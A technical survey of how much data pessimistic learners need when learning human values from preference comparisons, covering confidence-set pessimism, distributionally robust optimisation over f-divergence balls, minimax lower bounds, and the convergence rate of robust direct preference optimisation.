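# The Statistical Price of Pessimism When Learning Values from Finite Feedback

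## Two kinds of pessimism, and how the need for data is measured

Many AI systems learn what people value from samples of human judgement. Typically, a labeller reads two answers to the same request and marks the better one, and a system is trained on many such marks to favour the kind of answer labellers prefer. The number of marks is always finite, so they leave some questions about people's values open. A pessimistic learner rates each possible behaviour by its worst outcome among the possibilities still consistent with the data, then picks the behaviour with the best rating.

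Researchers have developed the idea in three literatures. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) trains a model against the worst data distribution within a set distance of the one that produced the data. Offline reinforcement learning learns how to act from a fixed record of past decisions. Preference learning fits a model to comparisons like the labeller's. In all three, guarantees for pessimistic learners often require far more data than guarantees for ordinary ones. Any method would need some of that extra data, but some is required only because of how the guarantee was proved. Anyone who wants pessimism as a safety measure, and has to pay for the labels, needs to know how much of the extra data is unavoidable.

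### A case with 400 comparisons

Suppose a developer's assistant asks a clarifying question whenever a request is ambiguous. To find out whether people would prefer a direct answer, the developer collects 400 comparisons between the two. Of these, 380 concern everyday matters such as cooking and travel, and 20 concern doses of medicine. Labellers prefer the direct answer in 228 of the everyday comparisons and 12 of the medical ones, which is 60 per cent in both cases.

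A learner that uses only averages switches to direct answers everywhere. A pessimistic learner also allows for the possibility that the 60 per cent is due to chance. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average strays from its true value, gives a 95 per cent margin of √(ln 40 / 2n) for a share measured on n comparisons. That is 7 percentage points for the everyday requests and 30 for the medical ones. True support for direct answers could therefore be as low as 53 per cent on cooking and travel, still a majority, but as low as 30 per cent on medicine. The pessimistic learner switches on the everyday requests and keeps the clarifying question for medicine. If the share stayed at 60 per cent, about 185 medical comparisons would be enough for it to switch there too. Additional comparisons about cooking, however many, would not reduce the medical margin.

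Now suppose the developer worries instead that the labellers do not resemble the eventual users, and so guards against any population within a total variation distance of 0.15 of the labellers. (Total variation is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event.) In the worst such population only 45 per cent want the direct answer, so the learner keeps the clarifying question even for cooking. More labels do not help here, because even with a million comparisons the estimate would be very close to 60 per cent and the worst case very close to 45.

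### Two worst cases, one formula

The caution about medicine is pessimism about sampling error, or sampling pessimism for short. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, write it in roughly this form:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over θ in Cₙ of J(π, θ)

A policy π is a rule for choosing an answer or action in each situation. J(π, θ) is the average reward the policy would earn if θ described what people want, measured against a reference point, as the example measured direct answers against the clarifying question. Cₙ is a confidence set containing every θ within a distance of order √(d/n) of the estimate, where d is the number of parameters. As n grows, the set shrinks toward the true θ. When there are only a few separate actions, the same idea takes the form of a lower confidence bound (LCB), which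 scores each action by its average result minus a penalty proportional to 1/√(number of times tried).

The caution about unrepresentative labellers is pessimism about a shift between training and use, or shift pessimism:

maximise over policies π: the minimum over Q with D(Q, P) ≤ ρ of the average reward under Q

Here P is the nominal distribution, which produced the data, and D is a measure of distance between distributions. The distributions Q that satisfy the condition form the ambiguity set, and ρ is its radius. The DRO literature usually uses losses instead of rewards, so max-min becomes min-max. The learner can't observe P, so in practice it centres the set on the sample.

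The second formula can serve either purpose, depending on the radius. Duchi and Namkoong (2018), in *Learning Models with Uniform Performance via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, explain that a modeller who cares about performance on the nominal distribution shrinks the radius as ρ/n, while one who wants robustness to shift keeps ρ fixed. Blanchet, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics*, add that a radius chosen against shift depends on the decision maker's attitude to risk, which makes the choice "not purely a statistical problem". Most existing bounds for DRO need a radius that vanishes as data accumulate, as Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*. In that regime DRO is a remedy for overfitting, and a learner described as robust can have no protection against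 a shift of fixed size.

Sampling pessimism has the same target as ordinary learning, the best policy, and differs only in method. The target of shift pessimism is the policy that would solve the robust problem if the learner knew P exactly. The targets differ, so the errors used to measure how much data each approach needs are not directly comparable.

### Comparisons, rewards and fixed datasets

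Theory needs a model of how labels arise. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a a hidden reward r(s, a) for the request s and sets

probability of preferring a to b = σ(r(s, a) − r(s, b)), with σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Equal rewards give a probability of one half. A 60 per cent preference corresponds to a reward gap of about 0.41, and the wide medical interval in the example corresponds to a gap between roughly −0.9 and 2.2. Comparisons reveal only differences in reward. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) shows that adding the same amount to the reward of every answer to a request changes neither the predicted preferences nor the best policy.

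Maximum likelihood fits the reward by choosing the parameters that make the observed labels most probable, which means minimising the average of −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). Most of the theory assumes a linear reward, r(s, a) = θ·φ(s, a), with d known features φ. The standard recipe for language models then trains a policy to maximise the fitted reward minus a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. The penalty is β times the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the policy's probabilities are from the reference policy's.

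Direct preference optimisation (DPO) merges the two steps. Rafailov and colleagues start from the known solution of the penalised problem, in which the best policy is proportional to the reference policy times exp(r/β). Solving for the reward gives β log(π/π_ref) plus a term that depends only on the request. That term cancels in the difference between two answers' rewards, so the likelihood of a comparison depends only on the policy, and the developer can maximise it without fitting a separate reward model. DPO is still maximum likelihood under Bradley-Terry, with the policy's parameters in place of the reward's.

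Preference data usually come as a fixed batch, which connects them to offline reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) defines that field as learning from previously collected data without collecting more, so the learner cannot try an action it is unsure about. *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (Jin, Yang and Wang, 2020) illustrates the danger with a set of actions that all have a true value of zero. If an action appears only once in the dataset, its average is very noisy and can easily be the highest by chance, and a learner that picks the highest average will then choose it. The LCB penalty is meant to prevent this mistake.

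### Three errors that are easy to confuse

The statement "the error falls as n^(-1/2)" is hard to interpret unless the type of error is specified. Parameter error is the distance between the estimated θ and the target θ. Excess loss is the learner's average loss minus the smallest achievable average loss. Value shortfall is the reward people lose because the learner follows its own policy instead of the best one.

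These three measures can differ widely, as the example shows. The reward gap estimated from the data is 0.41 in favour of direct answers. If the true gap is 0.2, the parameter error is about 0.2 and the excess loss about 0.005, but a learner that gives direct answers has zero shortfall, because direct answers are better. If the true gap is −0.2, the parameter error is about 0.6, the excess loss is about 0.05, and the same learner falls short by 0.2 on every request.

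Between those two cases the parameter error tripled and the excess loss rose about ninefold, because near its minimum a smoothly curved loss grows as the square of the distance from that minimum. A proof that excess loss falls as n^(-1/2) therefore shows, by this route alone, only that parameter error falls as n^(-1/4). Papers also state some parameter errors squared. Xu, Vemuri and colleagues (2025), in *Robust LLM Alignment via Distributionally Robust Direct Preference Optimization*, bound the squared error of their robust DPO by a multiple of n^(-1/2), so the unsquared error is at most of order n^(-1/4), compared with n^(-1/2) for ordinary DPO. *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward* (2025) reports a squared error of order d/n for a related method, which is n^(-1/2) in n when unsquared. All parameter errors below are unsquared.

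A small error in the estimated reward parameters does not guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues construct a problem with four actions in which the policy that maximizes the maximum-likelihood reward has an expected shortfall of at least 0.1 for every sample size n above one, even though their general bound on the parameter error shrinks as n^(-1/2). This is possible because the bound weights the error in each direction by how much the comparisons explore that direction. A large mistake about a rarely compared answer therefore adds little to the parameter error, but it may lead the policy to always choose that answer. On the same problem, the pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks as n^(-1/2).

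A definition of excess loss must also specify which distribution to average over. Duchi and Namkoong use excess worst-case loss over the ambiguity set, while Li and colleagues use the loss in the particular environment where the model is used.

### From rates to numbers of labels

Sample complexity is the number of data points that brings the chosen error below a level ε with high probability. The rate is how fast the error falls as n grows. Converting one into the other takes a line of algebra. If the error is C·n^(-1/2), reaching ε takes n = C²/ε². If it is C·n^(-1/4), reaching ε takes n = C⁴/ε⁴. With C set to 1:

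| Target error ε | Labels at rate n^(-1/2) | Labels at rate n^(-1/4) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 100 | 10,000 |
| 0.05 | 400 | 160,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 100,000,000 |

Halving the error requires four times as much data in the middle column and sixteen times as much in the last. Doubling the constant C increases the data requirement by the same factors.

Figures like these usually come from upper bounds. An upper bound is a proof that some method needs no more than a certain amount of data. It may be loose, meaning that the method actually needs less. A lower bound is a proof that no method can succeed with less than a certain amount of data on every problem in a stated class. The minimax rate is the best that any method can guarantee on the hardest problem in the class. The usual formulation, which *A Le Cam Type Bound for Adversarial Learning and Applications* (2020) reviews, takes each estimator's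 largest expected error over the class and finds the estimator for which this error is smallest.

A lower bound must hold for every possible method, and a standard way to prove one is to show that the data can't reliably distinguish two possible worlds. Suppose direct answers win with probability ½ + h in one world and ½ − h in the other, where h = 1/(4√n). Datasets of n comparisons from the two worlds are then hard to tell apart, because their distributions have a total variation distance of at most about one half. Le Cam's two-point lemma, as stated in *High-probability minimax lower bounds* (2024), then implies that any estimate of the probability has an expected error of at least about 1/(16√n) in at least one of the worlds. The observed share of wins has an expected error of at most 1/(2√n). Both bounds shrink as n^(-1/2), so that is the minimax rate, though their constants differ by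 a factor of eight. With 400 comparisons, the smallest worst-case expected error that any method can achieve is between about 0.003 and 0.025.

### What "price" can mean

A pessimistic learner can cost more than an ordinary one in the exponent, in the constant, or in average performance.

A worse exponent is the most serious penalty for anyone who needs high accuracy, because the gap widens as ε shrinks. Duchi and Namkoong prove that some ambiguity sets slow the minimax rate.

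A larger constant multiplies the number of samples needed by a fixed factor. Blanchet and colleagues describe a mild case. When the radius shrinks as 1/n, the DRO estimator keeps the n^(-1/2) rate and the same limiting variance as ordinary training, but it has an extra bias, also of order n^(-1/2). Constants in published bounds can also be larger than necessary because the proofs are cautious. *Minimax Optimality for Factored Optimal-Transport Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits* (2026) reports simulations on 58 reward distributions in which estimation errors shrank at about the predicted n^(-1/2) rate, but the theoretical radius was always at least 2.79 times the 95th percentile of the observed errors. A planner who treated the radius as the actual error would collect nearly eight times as many samples as needed, or more.

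Pessimism about shift can also lower average performance, and no amount of data recovers that loss. In the example, the shift-pessimistic learner keeps asking clarifying questions about cooking however much data it gets, and if the shift never comes, 60 per cent of users would have preferred the other reply. In a regression version from Duchi and Namkoong, one linear rule generates the outcome about 95 per cent of the time, and in the remaining cases the coefficient on one input is larger by 1. The fully robust solution sets that coefficient halfway between the two values, so it is wrong by a half in every case. In their simulations, more robust models had lower losses on the hard cases and slightly higher losses on average. Li and colleagues express this trade-off in a bound on deployment loss with separate terms. The term for sensitivity to shift falls as the radius grows, the penalty for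 robustness rises, and the remainder, which includes the statistical error, does not depend on the radius.

This last price can be zero. Duchi and Namkoong show that the robust and ordinary solutions are the same when a linear model is correct and its noise is symmetric with a single peak. Sampling pessimism also avoids this price, as long as data keep arriving wherever they are needed for the best policy.

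### When a cost is inherent

A data requirement is inherent only if a lower bound matches it for the same target and class of problems. If someone proves a better upper bound for that target and class, the earlier requirement came from the method or its proof. If neither result exists, whether the requirement is inherent remains unproved. The failure of one method doesn't prove it either. In the four-action problem of Zhu and colleagues, trusting the maximum-likelihood reward fails, but their pessimistic method succeeds.

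The same paper has a case that passes this test. It proves that when the comparisons represent the best policy's answers reasonably well, a property called coverage, no method can guarantee a shortfall below order √(d/n). The paper's pessimistic learner achieves that order, so pessimism does not worsen the rate for this class of problems, and better proofs cannot improve it.

The verdict can change with the class of problems. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, fix only the number of times each action appears in the dataset and allow any rewards, so the best action may be one that rarely appears in the data. The least-tried action then determines the minimax shortfall, and pessimistic, greedy and even optimistic rules all attain it up to a logarithmic factor. This is consistent with the result of Zhu and colleagues, because their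 class excludes problems where the best action rarely appears in the data, and pessimism does badly on those problems.

A class can also be too broad for its minimax rate to describe typical problems. Duchi and Namkoong warn that their slow rates need not reflect typical behaviour, and under suitable smoothness conditions the same estimator converges at n^(-1/2) in large samples. *Distributionally-Robust Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026) uses a narrower assumption, a margin condition that limits how often the available choices are nearly tied, to obtain a fast rate, meaning one better than n^(-1/2), for a shift-pessimistic problem. It is not known whether that rate holds when the radius is large.

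## Worst-case risk over shifted distributions: how rare events slow learning

When the radius stays fixed, the amount of data a robust learner needs depends on how it measures the distance between distributions. Much of the DRO literature uses f-divergences, a family that includes the KL divergence and the total variation distance. Some f-divergences keep the n^(-1/2) rate of ordinary learning. With others, the amount of data needed grows exponentially as the target error shrinks, or no amount of data is enough for every problem. Both problems come from events too rare to appear in the sample.

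### Reweighting within a budget

For a shifted distribution Q, the likelihood ratio L = dQ/dP records how much more common each outcome is than under the nominal distribution P, so an outcome that becomes three times as common has L = 3. An f-divergence applies a convex function f, with f(1) = 0, to this ratio and averages the result over P:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[f(L)]

The ambiguity set, or f-divergence ball, contains every Q for which this average is at most ρ. Blanchet and colleagues describe the worst case as an adversary who can reweight the samples by a limited amount. Here ρ sets the limit, and f determines how much each change in weight counts toward it. The adversary can make an existing outcome more common but can't create a new one, so any event with probability zero under P also has probability zero under Q. This condition is called absolute continuity.

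Duchi and Namkoong concentrate on the Cressie-Read family,

f_k(t) = (t^k − kt + k − 1) / (k(k − 1)), with k > 1

The penalty on a large weight t grows like t^k. Setting k = 2 gives the χ²-divergence, and letting k approach 1 gives the KL divergence. A smaller k penalizes large weights less, so the ball contains more extreme shifts.

Searching over every Q in the ball would be impractical, but the problem has a dual form that involves only P. For a loss ℓ,

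worst-case risk = minimum over η of: η + c · (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k\*)])^(1/k\*)

where k\* = k/(k − 1), c = (1 + k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k), and the subscript + replaces negative values by zero.

The upper-bound half of this result has a short proof. The weights average 1, so for any η the expected loss under Q is η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)], which is at most η + E_P[L(ℓ − η)₊]. Hölder's inequality bounds the last expectation by (E_P[L^k])^(1/k) times (E_P[(ℓ − η)₊^(k\*)])^(1/k\*). The budget constraint rearranges to E_P[L^k] ≤ 1 + k(k − 1)ρ, so the first factor is at most c. Every η therefore gives an upper limit on the worst case, and by duality the limit at the best η equals the worst case.

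Losses below η drop out of the formula, and the excess above η is raised to the power k\*. Guarding against shifted populations therefore means controlling the upper tail of the loss in the original population, which is harder to estimate than an average. Suppose a loss of 10 occurs once in 10,000 cases. It adds 0.001 to the mean loss. When k = 2, k\* is also 2, and the loss adds 0.01 to the mean square. When k = 1.25, k\* is 5, and the same loss adds 10 to the mean fifth power, so a sample that misses it gives a badly wrong estimate.

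### The minimax rate for power divergences

The natural estimator replaces P with the sample and then minimises the dual formula over both η and the model's parameters. For losses between 0 and M, Duchi and Namkoong prove that its excess worst-case loss is at most of order

n^(-1/max(k\*, 2)), up to logarithmic factors

For a single model, the proof first shows that the estimated worst-case risk stays close to its mean, then bounds the distance between that mean and the true worst-case risk. A fine grid over the possible models extends the result to all of them at once.

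They also prove a lower bound with the same exponent for any method that estimates the worst-case risk of a given model, and a similar bound for any method that chooses a model. To prove the second bound, they use the loss θx, with θ restricted to an interval, and turn the choice of θ into a test between distributions that are hard to tell apart. These bounds show that no method can improve the exponent for bounded losses in general.

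With k = 2, k\* is also 2 and the rate is n^(-1/2), as in ordinary learning. With k = 1.25 the rate is n^(-1/5), so halving the error takes 32 times as much data. If the constants were 1, an error of 0.1 would take 100,000 samples instead of 100. (Setting k = 4/3 gives n^(-1/4), the exponent in the bound for robust DPO, but that bound concerns parameter error, so the match is no evidence of a common cause.)

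The constants are much less certain than the exponents. With k = 2, ρ = 1/2, losses between 0 and 1, and a million samples, the upper bound for a single model guarantees an error below about 0.42 with 95 per cent probability, while the lower bound rules out only an expected error below about 0.00004. For losses that are always 0 or 1, a direct large-sample calculation gives the estimator a standard error of at most about 0.0007, so nearly all of the 0.42 comes from looseness in the proof. The upper bound for choosing among models also grows with the number of parameters, and Duchi and Namkoong leave open what the best dependence on that number is.

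### An event missing from the sample

Suppose the loss is 1 when an assistant's reply seriously harms the user and 0 otherwise, and that harm has probability p. The adversary wants to raise this probability to some larger q, which means giving the harmful cases a weight of q/p. When p is small, the main cost is p(q/p)^k / (k(k − 1)). Setting that equal to the budget ρ and solving for q gives

q ≈ (k(k − 1)ρ)^(1/k) · p^(1/k\*)

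For k = 2, the worst-case probability is exactly q = p + √(2ρp(1 − p)), as long as q is below 1. With ρ = 1/2, harm that occurs once in 10,000 replies has a worst-case probability of about 1 per cent. With k = 1.25 and the same ρ, the worst-case probability is 4.6 per cent.

Now let p = 1/(2n). With probability at least one half, a sample of n replies contains no harm and is indistinguishable from a sample from a world where harm is impossible. The worst-case risk in that world is zero, because the adversary has no harm to reweight. Le Cam's argument then implies that every estimator has an error of at least q/2, with probability at least one quarter, in at least one of the two worlds. The difference between the worlds matters little for an ordinary learner, because it changes the average loss by only 1/(2n).

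The table gives the worst-case probability q for this construction, with ρ = 1/2 in the first three balls and a radius of 0.15 for total variation. No estimator can rule out an error of half the value in each entry.

| Samples n | True probability of harm | Worst case, k = 2 | Worst case, k = 1.25 | Worst case, KL | Worst case, total variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 in 100 | 11% | 18% | 22% | 16% |
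| 5,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1.0% | 4.6% | 8.6% | 15% |
| 500,000 | 1 in a million | 0.10% | 1.6% | 5.1% | 15% |
| 50,000,000 | 1 in 100 million | 0.010% | 0.59% | 3.5% | 15% |

Each row has a hundred times as much data as the one above it. In the k = 2 column, the worst case falls about tenfold per row, which is the n^(-1/2) rate. In the k = 1.25 column, the decrease per row approaches a factor of 2.5, which is the n^(-1/5) rate. The KL column falls more and more slowly, and the last column hardly changes after the first row.

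The construction also explains the maximum in Duchi and Namkoong's exponent. When k is above 2, the contribution of unseen events shrinks faster than n^(-1/2), so ordinary sampling noise sets the rate. When k = 2, which gives the χ²-divergence, the two shrink at the same rate. When k is below 2, the contribution of unseen events shrinks more slowly than the noise and sets the rate. Shrinking the radius as ρ/n would remove this effect, but the learner would no longer be protected against a shift of fixed size.

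All these lower bounds assume that the data are drawn independently from P. A developer who searches for harmful cases, or who knows from another source how often they occur, has information that the two-world argument does not account for.

### KL balls need exponentially many samples

A more general account comes from Li (2026), in *Sample Average Approximation for Distributionally Robust Optimization with ϕ-divergences*. (Sample average approximation is the method of replacing P with the sample, and a φ-divergence is another name for an f-divergence.) Its central quantity is the growth function

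g(x) = f(x)/x, for x ≥ 1

Suppose the adversary makes an event x times as common, raising its probability from p to q = xp. This uses p·f(x) = q·g(x) of the budget ρ, so g(x) is the budget used per unit of final probability. If we ignore the small amount needed to lower the probability of everything else, the adversary can reach q from any starting probability p for which q·g(x) is at most ρ.

Multiplying an event's probability by x uses g(x) units of divergence per unit of its worst-case probability. For power divergences, g(x) grows like x^(k−1). For the KL divergence, g(x) = log x − 1 + 1/x, which grows so slowly that the worst-case distribution can give some events enormous weights. With a divergence limit of ρ = 1/2, an event can be raised to a probability of 5 per cent if g(x) is at most about 10, which allows log x of about 11, or a weight of roughly 60,000. An event that occurs about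 once in 1.2 million cases can therefore account for 5 per cent of the worst-case distribution.

Li turns this into a lower bound for every estimator. Suppose the loss lies between 0 and B. For small enough ε, some distribution P produces an error of at least ε/2, with probability at least one quarter, whenever

n ≤ (B/2ε) · g⁻¹(ρB/2ε)

For KL, g⁻¹(y) is nearly e^(y+1) when y is large. With B = 1 and ρ = 1/2, the theorem gives the following numbers. The last column shows how many samples Hoeffding's inequality requires to keep the error of an ordinary average below the same level with probability 3/4.

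| ε | Error that remains possible, ε/2 | KL worst case: not enough samples | Ordinary average: enough samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.025 | 4,000 | 1,700 |
| 0.025 | 0.0125 | 1.2 million | 6,700 |

Halving the error multiplies the ordinary requirement by four and the robust one by about 300. The robust factor grows with each halving, so halving the error again would multiply that requirement by much more than 300.

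These figures are also on the low side. To keep the proof simple, Li sets aside half of the budget for changing the common outcome's probability, although that change uses very little of it. Solving the KL constraint exactly for the same pair of worlds raises the two thresholds to about 580,000 and 26 billion.

Li proves an upper bound for sample average approximation that is also exponential. About exp(4ρB/ε)/ε² samples are enough for an error of ε, up to constants and logarithms. The proof caps the weights, which lowers the worst-case risk by at most Bρ/g(cap). Because g grows only logarithmically for KL, the cap has to be exponentially large before this reduction becomes negligible, and the number of samples grows with the cap.

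For the same final error, the exponent in the upper bound is sixteen times the exponent in the lower bound. At an error of 0.025 with ρ = 1/2, the exponential factor is e^5 in the lower bound and e^80 in the upper bound. Together, the two results show that the number of samples needed must grow exponentially as the error shrinks, for a KL ball of fixed radius when the only restriction on the problem is a bounded loss. The hardest-case error therefore falls only as 1/log n. A developer can't use these bounds to work out how many samples a particular accuracy will take.

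A hard limit on the weights avoids the problem. Conditional value-at-risk, the average loss in the worst fraction α of cases, corresponds to a ball in which no weight can exceed 1/α. Li finds that estimating it takes about B²/(αε²) samples, up to logarithmic factors, so the error still shrinks at the n^(-1/2) rate and α affects only the constant.

### When the price stops rising

For some divergences, including total variation, the Hellinger distance and the Cressie-Read family with k below 1, f grows no faster than linearly, so g(x) levels off. The adversary can then raise the event's probability to some fixed q, however rare the event was to begin with, which is why the total variation column of the table stays at 15 per cent.

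Li proves that for any estimator and any number of samples n, some P leaves an error above a fixed constant with probability at least one quarter. The constant depends on the divergence and the radius but not on n, so the minimax error does not approach zero as n grows.

The worst case was easy to estimate in the previous section's total variation example because both preferences were common, so a small error in the estimated share changed the worst case by the same small amount. The difficulty arises only when a bad outcome goes from impossible to barely possible. Under total variation with a radius of 0.15, that change raises the worst-case probability from 0 to 15 per cent.

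The jump exists because of absolute continuity, which keeps outcomes that P never produces out of the ambiguity set. If those outcomes are allowed, the worst case is 15 per cent on both sides of the edge, and the learner no longer has to find out which side it is on. Li notes that with this wider definition the required sample size stops depending on P, even for divergences with linear growth. The learner does need to know in advance how large a loss is possible, since the largest possible loss may never appear in the data.

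The wider set contains every distribution in the original one, so the learner becomes more pessimistic, yet it needs less data. Usually, guarding against more shifts makes estimation harder. Here, estimation was hard because the learner had to find out whether a rare outcome was possible at all, and a learner that assumes it is possible doesn't have to. The drawback is extra caution, because the learner then guards against harms that may not exist.

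### Why a fixed problem can still be fast

As the previous section noted, the same estimator can still converge at n^(-1/2). Duchi and Namkoong prove this for a fixed distribution P, where the parameter error multiplied by √n approaches a normal distribution. The theorem has several conditions:

- f must grow at least as fast as t^k for some k > 1, which excludes KL.
- The loss must be differentiable near the best parameters and must not change too abruptly there.
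- Moments of the loss up to order 2k\* must be finite, which means the tenth moment when k = 1.25. Bounded losses always satisfy this.
- The dual problem must have a single solution, with strictly positive curvature around it.

The limiting variance depends on the loss gradients multiplied by the worst-case weights, so it can be large when a few cases carry very large weights, even though the convergence rate is standard.

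The limit theorem and the minimax lower bound are compatible because the theorem holds for a fixed distribution as the sample size n grows, whereas the bound concerns the hardest distribution at each n, which can change with n.

The harmful-reply example makes the difference concrete. For a fixed small p, the observed frequency of harm has a standard error of about √(p/n). The worst-case probability is roughly a·p^(1/k\*), where a is a constant set by k and ρ, so a small error in p gets multiplied by the slope (a/k\*)·p^(1/k\* − 1). The standard error of the worst-case risk is therefore about

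(a/k\*) · p^(1/k\* − 1/2) · n^(-1/2)

For every fixed p, this falls as n^(-1/2), as the limit theorem suggests. But when k = 1.25, the factor in front contains p^(-0.3), which about quadruples each time p becomes a hundred times smaller. The approximation also needs many harmful cases in the sample, so it applies only when n is much larger than 1/p. At the edge of that range, where p is about 1/n, the formula gives n^0.3 · n^(-0.5) = n^(-1/5), which is the minimax rate. Every problem eventually reaches the n^(-1/2) rate, but rarer events require a larger n, so at any given n some problems have not reached it. When k = 2, the factor doesn't depend on p, so the rate for a fixed problem is the same as the rate for the hardest problem.

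A developer can't always tell from the data whether the fast phase has begun. Suppose harm occurs once in 10,000 replies and the developer has a sample of 5,000. There is a 61 per cent chance that the sample contains no harm. If it contains none, the estimated worst-case risk and its estimated standard error are both zero. A confidence interval based on the limit theorem's normal approximation would then contain only zero, although the true worst-case risk over a KL ball with ρ = 1/2 is 8.6 per cent.

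One way to get a fast guarantee for KL balls is to assume that very rare outcomes do not exist. *Distributionally Robust Batch Contextual Bandits* (2020) studies how to choose actions from logged data when the environment may shift within a KL ball. It assumes that every possible reward has probability at least b in each situation, or, for continuous rewards, density at least b. The estimated worst-case value of a policy then has an error of order n^(-1/2). For rewards with finitely many values between 0 and M, the paper explains this rate by showing that a small change in the reward distribution, measured in total variation, changes the worst-case value by at most 2M/b times as much. The assumption rules out the world with p = 1/(2n) once n exceeds 1/(2b).

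*Near-Optimal Sample Complexities of Divergence-based S-rectangular Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2025) relies on a similar quantity, the minimum support probability, in sequential decision problems. According to the paper, the KL error can shrink arbitrarily slowly without a lower bound on this probability.

How much this helps depends on how rare the relevant outcomes are. In the contextual bandit paper, the bound on the learned policy's shortfall is proportional to 1/(b√n), so the number of samples needed to guarantee a given shortfall grows as 1/b². If b is 0.1, the extra factor is 100. For a harm that occurs once in a million cases, b can be no larger than one in a million, so the factor is at least 10¹². Some of that factor may come from the proof, but the table shows that part of it is unavoidable. With 500,000 samples and a harm this rare, any method can still have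 an error of about 2.5 percentage points.

One might still suspect that the slow rates depend on an artificial two-valued loss. A different problem studied by Namkoong, Ma and Glynn (2022), in *Minimax Optimal Estimation of Stability Under Distribution Shift*, suggests otherwise. They reverse the usual question and ask how small a KL shift would be enough to raise a system's average cost to a chosen level y. They restrict the costs to a fairly narrow class, with continuous distributions allowed and tails that decay roughly like e^(−σt), where σ is fixed. A second parameter, α, lies between 1/2 and 1 and limits how strongly the adversary must tilt the distribution toward high costs. The minimax rate is

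n^(-min(1/2, α/(σy))), up to logarithmic factors

When α = 0.75 and σ = 1, the average cost is at most 1. The estimator converges at the ordinary n^(-1/2) rate for a rise in average cost to y = 1.5 or less, but the rate slows to n^(-1/4) for a rise to 3 and to n^(-1/10) for a rise to 7.5. It slows because the estimator averages exp(λR), an exponential of the cost R, and λ grows with y. Once λ is large enough, exp(λR) has infinite variance, so a few extreme observations dominate the average.

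Lighter tails make the problem harder at a given y because the costs that matter appear less often in the data. The result also depends on σ being fixed. Namkoong and colleagues show that if the class contains even two distributions with slightly different decay rates, the expected error can't fall faster than 1/log n.

Robust training can still help on small datasets despite its slow worst-case rates. In a simulation, Duchi and Namkoong trained linear classifiers on only 100 examples, with five input features and 10 per cent of the labels wrong. They then rotated the true decision rule to create a shift. With no rotation, ordinary training had the lowest average loss and the robust version with k = 1.5 had the highest. Under large rotations the order reversed, and k = 1.5 did best, although its minimax rate is only n^(-1/3). The experiment doesn't measure a convergence rate, and its setup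 favoured robust training in one respect, because the roughly ten mislabelled examples in each training set made high-loss cases common in the data.

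## Robust preference optimisation: the n^(-1/4) rate and the proof behind it

Xu and colleagues proved an n^(-1/4) bound for their two robust versions of DPO and left open whether a better rate is possible. The slow exponent comes from one step in their proof, not from rare events, which explain the slow rates in the previous section. A different proof has since given a faster rate for a closely related method.

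### What robust DPO minimises

Each data point z consists of a prompt, two answers drawn independently from the same starting policy, and a label marking which answer was preferred. The DPO loss is ℓ(z; θ) = −log σ(βh), where h is log(π_θ/π_ref) for the chosen answer minus the same quantity for the rejected one. Robust DPO minimises the worst-case average of this loss over an ambiguity set of fixed radius ρ.

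The adversary acts on the whole data point, so it can change the mix of prompts, the answers and the labels. KL DPO uses a KL ball, so the adversary can only reweight comparisons that P already produces. Wasserstein DPO uses the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest total, over all ways of moving probability to turn one distribution into the other, of the amount moved times a power of the distance it travels. This adversary can turn a comparison into a nearby one that P never produces, and the modeller has to define what counts as nearby.

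The theory covers log-linear policies, in which π_θ(a|s) is proportional to exp(θ·ψ(s, a)). The features ψ are known and have length at most 1, and θ has length at most B. The normalising constants cancel, so h becomes (θ − θ_ref)·x, where x is the feature vector of the chosen answer minus that of the rejected one. DPO is then a logistic regression on feature differences. Its loss is convex, and along the direction x its curvature is at least β² times

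γ = e^(4βB) / (1 + e^(4βB))²

A single comparison adds curvature only along x, so the data must include comparisons that together cover every feature direction. Xu and colleagues assume that this coverage holds even after the adversary has changed the data. Formally, for every Q in the ambiguity set, the average of xxᵀ under Q has no eigenvalue below some κ > 0.

Let θ₀ be the solution of the true robust problem and θₙ the solution with the sample in place of P. For Wasserstein DPO, with probability at least 1 − δ,

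‖θₙ − θ₀‖² ≤ (K / (β²γκ)) · √(8 ln(2/δ) / n)

where K = ln(1 + e^(4βB)) is the largest possible loss. Taking the square root gives n^(-1/4). The bound for KL DPO has the same form, with K replaced by a factor that can be exponentially large.

The radius ρ does not appear in the Wasserstein bound. As ρ shrinks to zero, Wasserstein DPO becomes ordinary DPO, whose error falls as n^(-1/2), but the bound stays at n^(-1/4). The slower rate therefore comes from the proof rather than the method, at least in that limit.

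### From loss to parameters

Write L(θ) for the true worst-case loss and Lₙ(θ) for its estimate from the sample. The proof has three steps.

1. **Bound the gap between Lₙ and L.** By duality, the worst case equals a minimum over a single number, which acts as a price for moving probability. In this form the data enter only through the average of a function with values between −K and 0. Hoeffding's inequality then bounds the gap by t = K√(ln(2/δ) / 2n).
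2. **Bound the excess loss.** Split L(θₙ) − L(θ₀) into three parts: L(θₙ) − Lₙ(θₙ), Lₙ(θₙ) − Lₙ(θ₀), and Lₙ(θ₀) − L(θ₀). The middle part is at most zero because θₙ minimises Lₙ. Each of the others is at most t, so the excess loss is at most 2t.
3. **Convert loss into distance.** Under coverage, the average loss for each Q has curvature at least m = β²γκ in every direction, and so does the maximum of these functions. The excess loss is therefore at least (m/2)‖θₙ − θ₀‖².

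These steps give ‖θₙ − θ₀‖² ≤ 4t/m, which is the theorem. The loss error shrinks as n^(-1/2), so taking the square root in the last step gives a rate of n^(-1/4) for ‖θₙ − θ₀‖.

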